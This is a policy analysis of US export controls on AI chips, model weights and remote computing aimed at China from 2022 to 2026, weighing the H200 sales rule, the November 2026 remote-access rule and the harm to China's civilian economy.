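A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can write faster for a single user, and most of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity goes unused. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, so arithmetic capacity matters more and the H20's advantage shrinks.

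In 2022 officials were mainly concerned with training. By early 2025, developers were building models that wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered, so running a model took a larger share of the total computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the limits on AI chips were still not based on memory size or speed.

BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but the rule did not apply to memory packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore still buy the same kind of memory attached to an H20.

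### The H20 reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration closed this gap with private letters. The letters told Nvidia, AMD and Intel that they now needed licences for chips they had been free to sell, and that applications would be denied by default. These chips included the H20, which had been legal since October 2023. Triolo notes that BIS never published the new technical limits. Without an official figure, it was harder for companies to design another chip for China that complied with the rule, as Nvidia had done twice before.

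The administration reversed the ban that summer and in August agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell the restricted chips in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump called the H20 "obsolete". An unnamed administration official told The Wire China that the policy was still stricter than Biden's, which had not required licences for the H20. Former Biden officials replied that they would eventually have banned it.

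Sullivan objected to any such deal, saying that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation" because they protected national security and the American lead in AI. A limit that the government will relax for money or minerals is less credible to allies who have given up their own sales to support it. Liza Tobin, a China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said the H20 helped China cope with its present shortage of chips while it pursued its long-term goal of making its own.

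David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted Chinese developers to stay "addicted" to American technology. Software written for one maker's chips is slow and expensive to move to another's. Huang said nearly half the world's AI developers were in China. If they built on Nvidia's software, other countries might do the same, and Huawei would find it harder to attract customers.

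Stating this aim publicly can undermine it, because Chinese buyers hear it too. Triolo reports that Beijing reacted badly to the talk of addiction and probably told Chinese firms not to buy the H20.

Selling does not always prevent substitution either. Allen points out that the United States did not restrict exports in solar cells or electric cars, yet China came to dominate solar manufacturing and produce formidable carmakers. In 2019, before any significant US control applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on replacing American technology. It feared future controls, and the US government cannot easily remove that fear by offering to sell again.

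Trump also said in August 2025 that he might allow a version of Nvidia's newest chip, the B300, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. The B300 scores about 56,000, so a version with half the performance would score about 28,000, nearly twice as much as an H100. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, told The Wire China that selling unlimited numbers of them would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more. The same objection applies to any rule that limits the power of each chip but not the number sold, as the rules for China did until 2026.

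### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump chose to allow the H200, an unmodified chip from the generation before the B300. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Applications to export certain chips to users in China or Macau moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chips met three conditions:

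- a total processing performance below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second
- commercial availability in the United States when BIS published the rule

These were the first published limits for China to cover a processor's own memory bandwidth. The H200 falls within them, as does AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900 and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. As in 2022, officials appear to have set the limits around particular products.

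The rule also caps each chip model's total exports to China and Macau, measured by processing performance, at 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the model came out. If Americans had bought one million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000. Because the cap counts past sales, a seller can export a large number at once if Americans have already bought many. Once American customers move on to newer models, the cap stops rising. But each model has its own cap, so the rule does not limit China's total purchases across all models.

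An applicant has to certify several other things:

- *American supply.* The exports will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity needed for them.
- *Users.* The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access to them.
- *Customer checks.* The buyer screens its own customers, and the applicant describes how. The applicant also lists any cloud customers in or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
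- *Models.* A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on weights trained on them to users that the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- *Security.* The buyer has physical protection for the chips.
- *Testing.* An independent laboratory, with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale, confirms each shipment's specifications on American soil. It may test a sample instead of every chip.

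The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from a third country and for sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before they go to China, which lets the laboratory test them and the government collect a 25 percent tariff. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the rule and an accompanying proclamation carried out Trump's promise to allow the sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

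The performance limits and the volume cap are the strongest parts of the rule because they are much easier to check. A laboratory can measure a chip before it is exported, and BIS can compare sales figures. The ban on military use is the weakest part, because an American exporter has to rely largely on its customer's word about who will log in to a data centre in China next year.

### What the H200 would give away

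Supporters argued that limited sales would keep Nvidia and AMD in the Chinese market, and that the revenue would support research and jobs at home. They also expected the sales to keep Chinese companies on American software, reveal more about what those companies were doing, and avoid the retaliation that bans had provoked. Triolo adds that the likely buyers were private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose uses were overwhelmingly civilian, and that the H200 was more than 18 months behind the best chips.

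Opponents said the chips would help Chinese developers train and run better models, and that each concession would make the next one easier. Six days before Trump's announcement, Allen told the senators that computing power was America's largest single advantage over China in AI. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been in China without the controls. He also cited a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who had called the shortage of chips and computing resources its most severe problem.

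Del Sozzo and colleagues provide figures for both sides. Allowing the H200 reduced the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best that Nvidia could sell to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The 2022 rule, which let through the H800, would coincidentally have allowed the same gap. But the H200 was only slightly better than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, so a supporter could say that it gave China little it did not already have.

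But Huawei's production capacity was only 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, and was forecast to fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. A Chinese company that wanted 100,000 good chips might not be able to buy them domestically at any price. H200 sales would therefore mainly give China more chips, many of which would add to Huawei's output rather than replace it. This is a strong reason to judge the rule mostly by its volume cap. It also weakens the claim that selling the H200 would hold back Huawei, since Huawei could probably sell every chip it made anyway.

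### Triolo's sliding scale

Triolo argues that a fixed limit is already going out of date as officials write it. In October 2022 BIS defined advanced processors as those with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, although leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. Chinese companies have since gone well beyond the 2022 limits. In a fast-moving industry, a fixed limit covers more ordinary products every year, so a "small yard" of restricted technology grows without any decision to enlarge it.

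He sets out three options for chips and chipmaking equipment: a complete ban, sales under the existing limits, or a sliding scale based on how the industry develops. He prefers the sliding scale, with a standing panel of technical advisers and regular reviews of the limits. Enforcement staff could then stop chasing smuggled A100s and concentrate on the newest chips. Companies could also plan ahead, instead of spending heavily to redesign a chip that the government then bans.

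The main difficulty is deciding how large the lead should be. People described the H200 as one generation behind, 18 months behind, or 3.54 times slower, and its arithmetic is no faster than that of the H100, which came out in 2022. A permanent formula would give quite different results depending on which measure it used. Triolo suggests treating Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in late 2026, or its successor Feynman as the new cutting edge. When he wrote, American companies were still installing Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. A rule that restricted only Rubin would have let China buy Blackwell chips at about the same time as those companies, so his proposed limit is much looser than the principle he defends.

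A sliding scale makes most sense for incremental capabilities, because an army with older chips remains somewhat behind and the United States still earns money from the sales. It offers less protection against dangers such as AI hacking, where Remler argues that the rival's absolute level of capability matters more than the size of the American lead. The rival still gets the computing power it needs to reach a dangerous level, only later. Anyone who expects a transformative capability soon has good reason to prefer a fixed limit, at least until the United States has time to prepare its defences.

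### What China accepted

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then imposed its own limits. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips per company, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. By August, H200 sales required permission from both governments.

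The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, adds that he was including exports to Hong Kong. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Exports were small even though Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

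Sales grew in the autumn and then stopped. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power.

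About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is roughly three times the number of chips in the world's largest AI data centre in March 2025. It is hard to reconcile with Kress's figure of $2.4 billion for Nvidia's sales. Allen put the price of leading AI chips at $25,000 to $60,000, and even at the lower price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 96,000. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong came from sales that Kress's figure did not cover, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

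Beijing's refusal weakens the case for a lag that keeps China buying American chips. The H200 was better than any Chinese chip, Chinese companies wanted it, and the United States was willing to sell it, but the Chinese government still chose to put up with a shortage. It let some chips in, which suggests it wanted to relieve the worst of the shortage without letting its companies become dependent again.

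### Limits set by Congress

The chip limits have changed so often partly because BIS can change them without Congress. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. They also attached two more chip measures, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

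Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, gave it on 3 December. The Banks measure would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while the government was still allowing H200 sales case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). House Republicans released the text of the whole bill on 8 December. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling, and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote within days.

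A limit in law would be harder for a president to trade away, which would answer much of Sullivan's objection. It would also be harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong, as the 2022 limit did within a year. The Blackwell ban's 18-month term reduces that danger, but it also makes the ban less strict than it looks. If the bill passes in December, the term will end in mid-2028, the year Nvidia plans to release Feynman, two generations after Blackwell. If Congress let the ban lapse then, China could apply to buy chips a couple of generations behind the best, the lead that Sullivan said in 2022 was no longer enough.

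## Separating dangerous uses and models from ordinary ones

A limit on chip performance affects an online shop and a laboratory that trains models for the PLA alike, since both can use the same chip. To distinguish between them, a government has to control something other than the hardware. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States tried controlling finished models, access to two specific models, and what customers run on rented chips. Such controls can restrict harmless activity, miss dangerous activity, or depend on facts that a dishonest customer can easily fake.

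### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training. Developers would have needed authorisation to send such weights to a broad set of countries, although an exception covered some companies based on where they were headquartered. The control also applied to certain weights produced abroad on chips that relied on American technology, so developers could not avoid it just by training in another country.

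Few organisations can afford a training run of that size. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40 percent of their top speed, each does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a developer with 30,000 of them would need about 96 days:

10^26 / (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

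The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate before training whether a model will cross it. They can't do this with a capability threshold, because they learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and users often find abilities that the tests missed. A high compute threshold also excludes most civilian software. A hospital's program for reading scans, for example, takes far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

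A model above the threshold will still be used mostly for harmless work, such as answering customers' questions, and the same weights are used for both harmless and dangerous work. A control on weights causes less collateral harm than that overlap suggests, because most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, and a foreign bank could have kept doing so without a licence for the weights.

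The threshold would have missed more over time. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match the original 10^26 model with an eighth of the compute, well below the limit. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies train above the limit, including those far behind the frontier. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability without a training run of the same size.

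The treatment of open models looks stranger, because a developer would have needed permission to send a model's weights to one bank in a country the rule covered, but not to publish them for everyone, including the PLA. This made sense for models already on the internet, which no licence requirement can recall, but it left a gap for future models. Few developers would publish their best model merely to avoid a licence, though, because they could then no longer charge for exclusive access to it.

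Few companies can carry out such a large training run, and it is hard to hide one from a government that is looking for it, so disguise would have been a smaller problem. Theft would have been a bigger problem, because a licence requirement does not stop a spy from copying the weights. A control on weights can at most give developers a reason to guard them better.

None of this was ever tested in practice. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026, noting that it had "never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal also removed the export category for model weights. By then, the government had tried a much more direct way of restricting a model.

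### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

Controlling weights does not stop a foreign user from querying a model on an American server. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic covered that kind of use. From 12 June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

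By naming the models, officials avoided the main weakness of a compute threshold, because they could act against any model that worried them, however little compute had gone into it. They also did not need a definition that would soon be out of date. But they distinguished very crudely between users. A Canadian hospital and a Chinese military institute both needed a licence, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

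A developer offering an online service can usually tell where a request comes from and who is paying, but neither fact establishes the user's nationality. A foreign engineer may work in the Chicago office of an American customer, and a single business account may serve an app with thousands of users the developer has never dealt with. A developer that must immediately exclude every foreigner, and faces penalties for missing one, has few options other than shutting the service down completely.

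The shutdown also made the order much harder to evade. If Americans had kept access to the models, a Chinese laboratory could have paid an American intermediary to pass its questions along, as Chinese buyers reportedly did to rent restricted chips from Amazon. The order did not cover other developers' models, so its value depended on whether Mythos and Fable could do something dangerous that no model still available to foreigners could do.

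### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The order also raised a legal question about remote access to models. When someone in Berlin sends a question to a model on a server in Virginia, the server sends back an answer while the model's weights stay in Virginia. Export law plainly covers sending the weights to Berlin, but it is much less clear that it covers sending the answer.

BIS's past opinions favour the view that giving foreigners remote access to a model is not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS historically did not count it as an export when a company let foreigners remotely use software hosted on an American server. This held as long as the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A person chatting with Claude cannot download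 it, so on this reading the government had no export to license.

The government's best argument starts from the condition about code and controlled technology. BIS developed its position for ordinary hosted software, but a frontier model can generate new programs and technical instructions that nobody put into it. If a model generated instructions for making a controlled item for a user in Shanghai, those instructions might themselves be an export of technology, even though the weights never moved.

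That argument supports requiring a licence for some answers, but the June order covered all of them, and most contain nothing that export law restricts. Officials could reply that nobody can predict which answers a model will give, so they have to restrict access to the whole model to prevent the dangerous ones. This might be sensible policy, but it is a poor interpretation of "export". By the same reasoning, an American engineer would need a licence to talk to any foreigner, because the engineer might reveal something controlled.

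The government has not published the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on this argument or a better one. The rule it issued in November did not settle the matter either. Wiley's lawyers think the rule materially narrowed, but did not entirely overturn, BIS's older position on remote access.

Even if the order was lawful, it would make more sense as an emergency measure than as lasting policy. If a new model could find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids, for instance, a few weeks without foreign access might give defenders time to repair the worst of them. This would harm many ordinary users, but only briefly. A permanent ban would keep harming them long after other developers had matched the model, even as the benefit to American defenders shrank.

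### How the November 2026 rule controls rented compute

Restricting American models does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips abroad and training its own model. The think tank IAPS explains in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that existing US law does not clearly cover such rentals, and that the bill of that name would give BIS authority over them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House passed a version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving BIS such broad power over an international service.

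The administration acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and relies on existing authority over goods. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although it carries BIS's name. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

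The licence requirement applies to supplying the chips, not to renting access to them. This lets BIS influence rentals without abandoning its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is and covers indirect as well as direct access. Officials review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

BIS justifies the rule by what advanced models could do for a rival's armed forces and spies. It lists these threats:

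- better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction
- organised spying through computer networks, and attacks that disrupt chosen targets
- theft of algorithms
- weaponised disinformation

All four depend on what someone does with a model, which a chip supplier cannot observe. BIS therefore uses the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered as substitutes. Its limit is an aggregate total processing performance (the sum of the scores of all the chips involved) of 12,000,000. A data centre can have up to 758 H100s, 2,403 A100s or about 214 of Nvidia's newer B300s without exceeding it.

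An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without reaching the limit at any of them, but it could not use all 7,000 for one training run without connecting the sites, and BIS would then probably count them together. It could easily run finished models at all ten sites, because different users' questions can be processed on separate chips. The rule is therefore harder to evade for training than for everyday use, although BIS wants to restrict both.

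### What the compute limit catches and misses

The limit can be compared with the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives a top speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips again achieve 40 percent of that, the data centre performs 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, and reaching 10^26 would take:

10^26 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

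Training with 8-bit numbers might halve the time, but no developer would spend five years on one model. A Chinese company that stayed within the limit at a single site could not train a frontier model there quickly enough to be useful.

A company limited to renting 758 H100s could still train a good model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours to train on H800 chips. H100s are at least as fast, so 758 of them could repeat the work in about five months. If training methods keep improving, the same 758 chips will produce better models every year. A fixed limit on rented compute therefore loses its effect, just as a fixed limit on training compute does, unless BIS keeps lowering it.

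Narrow military applications need much less computing power. Suppose a Chinese institute wants to train software that picks out vehicles in drone images. Chinese military researchers already do this with published algorithms, and a few dozen chips would probably be enough. The institute could rent them abroad without bringing the data centre anywhere near the limit. Other controls on military users might still apply, but they depend on the operator finding out who the customer is.

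The same limit protects most civilian users, since a Chinese hospital, university department or small manufacturer is unlikely to need 758 H100s by itself. But a large carmaker training driver-assistance software or a company offering translation to millions of people might need that many, and would then need a supplier with a licence. Case-by-case review could allow such sales, but officials would have to judge each project from what the applicant told them.

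In practice, the limit sorts projects by how much computing they need, which helps identify frontier models more than it helps identify dangerous projects. If the greatest danger comes from general-purpose models trained on huge numbers of chips, the limit fits the principle that higher stakes justify more collateral harm. It fits that principle much less well if the danger comes from many small military programs.

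### Ownership, location and changes of use

A Chinese company that wants to exceed the limit could rent through a firm in another country. BIS therefore requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check carefully who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This makes shell companies less useful, but the licence requirement still depends on what the supplier knows, and a front company with a respectable local owner and a false business plan could pass the checks.

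The rule also applies when a data centre's customers change after the chips arrive. If an operator equips a data centre for European customers and later rents it to a Chinese company above the limit, the operator needs a licence for the new use. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a chip holder who took no part in the original sale. The rule still covers a chip after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

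BIS was more cautious about data centres that already served such customers when the rule came out. Those that want to continue must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This threat to their future chip supply should work on operators that need new chips every few years, but less well on those that plan to earn what they can from their present chips and then close. Morrison Foerster also call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

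BIS no longer relies on what suppliers know when advanced chips are sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to any customer there except companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, which are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls.

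A licence requirement for a whole country is much harder to escape with a false customer name, but it also catches far more harmless trade. A Brazilian bank buying chips for its own fraud detection now needs its supplier to get a licence, even if no Chinese company will ever use them. An American-owned data centre in the same city does not need one, although a Chinese customer could lie to its staff just as easily. BIS can put more pressure on an American parent company, which partly justifies the difference, but the rule still burdens foreign operators more than American ones with the same customers.

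The rule quickly affected business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that the firm had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of that business may have been what BIS wanted to stop, but halting shipments to whole countries suggests that suppliers found it safer to stop than to work out which customers were harmless, much as Anthropic had in June.

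BIS also tried to prevent disguise at an earlier stage. A company can design its own AI chip and have a factory in a third country make it, while claiming that the chip is for something ordinary. Factories and packaging companies must therefore presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country to which exports need a licence. The burden of proof sensibly falls on the company that knows most about the chip, but an honest designer of an unusual chip may have trouble proving that it is not meant for data centres.

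### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts one use by name from its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". They use people's past behaviour to predict which products they might buy or which videos they might watch, and show the most likely choices first.

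In the example of a Chinese internet company that wants several thousand AI chips, the exemption would let the company rent them abroad to recommend products but not to train a frontier model. A limit on chip performance could not allow one use while blocking the other. The distinction also fits the usual tests of military value, because software that recommends products adds very little to an army.

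The exemption is harder to justify for social media, because BIS lists weaponised disinformation among the threats, and a government that controlled a recommender system could use it to show propaganda to hundreds of millions of people. But a social media company could promote a chosen set of posts with very little computing power, so denying it advanced chips would make its ordinary recommendations worse without doing much to prevent the propaganda. The exemption is therefore defensible, even though the BIS statement about threats is too simple.

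It is harder to check that a customer is telling the truth. Operators can see how much power the chips use and how much data moves between them. Traditional recommender systems spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables of users and products, while training a language model keeps thousands of chips busy with arithmetic for weeks. An attentive operator might notice the difference, but some newer recommender systems use the same basic design as language models, which makes the two harder to distinguish from outside. An operator that earns money from the customer also has little reason to look closely.

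A company that both recommends videos and develops language models, as ByteDance does, can cheat most easily. Such a company could rent chips for recommendations, use them for that during the busy evening hours, and train a model on them overnight. The training would need a licence if it took the data centre over the limit, but no one could enforce that requirement without discovering the training.

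Honest use of rented chips can also help a rival's frontier models, because computing power is interchangeable. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 chips at home and uses 4,000 of them for recommendations. If it moves that work to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, as the exemption allows, it can train models on all 10,000 chips at home instead of 6,000, even though everything it said about the rented chips was true. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects a related shift, with Chinese laboratories training models in China and running them overseas.

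Inspecting the rented chips more closely would not prevent this, because the company is using them as it promised. A retailer that trains no advanced models would have no dangerous use for the chips it freed, although it could rent them to someone who does. BIS could reduce the problem by considering everything a company does with its computing power and limiting the exemption for companies that also develop frontier models. Some of China's largest internet companies would then face tighter limits on their ordinary business because they also develop such models.

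## Harm to the rival's civilian economy

A restriction on chips also harms people who have no connection with the rival's army. A Chinese hospital may wait longer for software that reads scans, and a start-up may pay more to train a model. On Tarun Chhabra's principle, officials should accept more of this harm when the military stakes are higher. But harm of this kind can have three different places in their thinking:

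- *Intended harm* is part of the purpose. If Chinese civilians did not suffer, officials would think the restriction had failed.
- *Accepted harm* is a cost that officials foresee but do not want. They would avoid it if they could do so without losing the military benefit.
- *Welcomed harm* is a bonus that officials do not announce. They would impose the restriction for military reasons anyway, but they are glad to slow a competitor and make no effort to spare it.

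The hospital's patients wait just as long whether the government welcomes the harm or only accepts it. But if officials could later reduce the harm easily, those who only accept it should do so, while those who welcome it will not.

The United States openly intends some of the harm, for reasons that have little to do with war. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis (Kot, 2025), found that the number of Chinese companies and other bodies on the US Entity List for human rights abuses rose from none in May 2019 to 76 in March 2025. Several were AI companies that had helped with government surveillance in Xinjiang. The United States wanted to disrupt that work, and the dispute is about the harm to everyone else.

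### Official claims and China's reply

On 20 April 2023, six months after the first broad chip controls, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied that the United States was trying to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization" (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*). She admitted that US security measures might have economic effects, and promised to keep the measures narrow and limit spillovers. A week later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade". He said the controls would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance", and pointed out that trade between the two countries had just set a record.

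Yellen and Sullivan described harm that the United States was willing to accept, but the Chinese government says the harm is intended. The day after Yellen spoke, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that the United States really wanted to "take away the right to development from China" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on April 21, 2023*, 2023). He was answering a question about planned limits on American investment, not replying to Yellen. In early May his colleague Mao Ning said that Washington wanted to keep all developing countries at the lower end of the industrial chain, the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported.

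In November 2023, Xi Jinping told President Biden in person that stifling China's technology was "nothing but a move to contain" its development, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The ministry's account also records Biden saying that he did not seek to contain China and was glad to see it prosper.

These statements are weak evidence of intent, because Washington wanted to reassure Beijing and its own allies, and Beijing wanted to discredit the controls. The US government's actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Officials who wanted to hurt ordinary Chinese businesses would hardly have exempted recommender systems from the November 2026 rule. But according to Triolo, the official reason for putting the memory maker YMTC on the Entity List was that it might supply Huawei with memory for consumer devices such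 as smartphones, and it is hard to see what military capability the listing denied China.

Supporters of the controls have also praised their commercial results. Allen told the Senate that Apple, TSMC and Nvidia benefited greatly from the early restrictions on Huawei. Kot notes that in 2022 Allen described the new controls as designed to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the motive with the method. Export control experts Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, quoted by Kot, say that the US government came to see China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers as a security risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". If officials fear what frontier models could do for the PLA, and civilian companies develop those models, then the restriction works by slowing those companies. Yellen could therefore be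 right that the motive was security even if Xi is right that the method was to hold back Chinese technology. Much of the harm to AI developers is intended, while officials accept or welcome the harm to most of the developers' customers, including hospitals.

### Telling civilian use from military use

Supporters justify the harm by arguing that outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese buyer is using the technology for civilian purposes, that military-civil fusion can move it to the army even if the buyer is, and that the possible military loss is far larger than the civilian harm.

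Kot calls the ease of telling civilian from military use *distinguishability*, which depends partly on the technology. Kot uses a framework from Alan Hickey, an analyst at OpenAI, that looks at four features of an AI model: what went into it, what it can do, what people use it for, and how far its civilian and military settings overlap. A model that reads chest scans is easy to classify because its developers trained it on medical images for one job. A frontier model is much harder to classify, and the chips used to train both kinds of model are harder still. The first claim is therefore strongest for the items that the United States restricts most.

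Military and civilian uses can also be told apart by who the buyer is, and for years the United States relied on this. Under a 1996 rule, American companies could sell computers to civilian users in China without a licence if the machines performed no more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second, the measure used at the time. The limit for military users was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule confirmed the policy of approving exports for civilian uses and refusing those that would directly and significantly help China's armed forces. In 2020, about 98 percent of the $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use goods exported to China went without a licence.

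In Kot's account, officials gave up on this approach for advanced chips because they came to see links to the army throughout Chinese industry. The number of Chinese organizations on the Entity List for supporting military uses rose from 132 to 712 between May 2019 and March 2025. But those figures measure American suspicion, and Kot says he studies perceptions in a single case. Officials can also be wrong about military links. The Defense Department removed the phone maker Xiaomi from its list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued, although some analysts suspected that the department gave way to avoid revealing classified evidence.

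Hostility may also make civilian uses look military. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because both countries opposed the Soviet Union, so it had no need to tell military users from civilian ones. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted wartime cargo into goods for war, goods with both uses, and goods unlikely to help an army, but governments dropped these distinctions in both world wars because almost any trade could free resources for fighting. Kot concedes that fear of China might explain both the stricter controls and the belief that its civilian companies can't be told apart from its military. To separate the effect of hostility from that of distinguishability, researchers would need to compare periods that were equally hostile but differed in how easily civilian and military uses could be told apart, and such periods may not exist.

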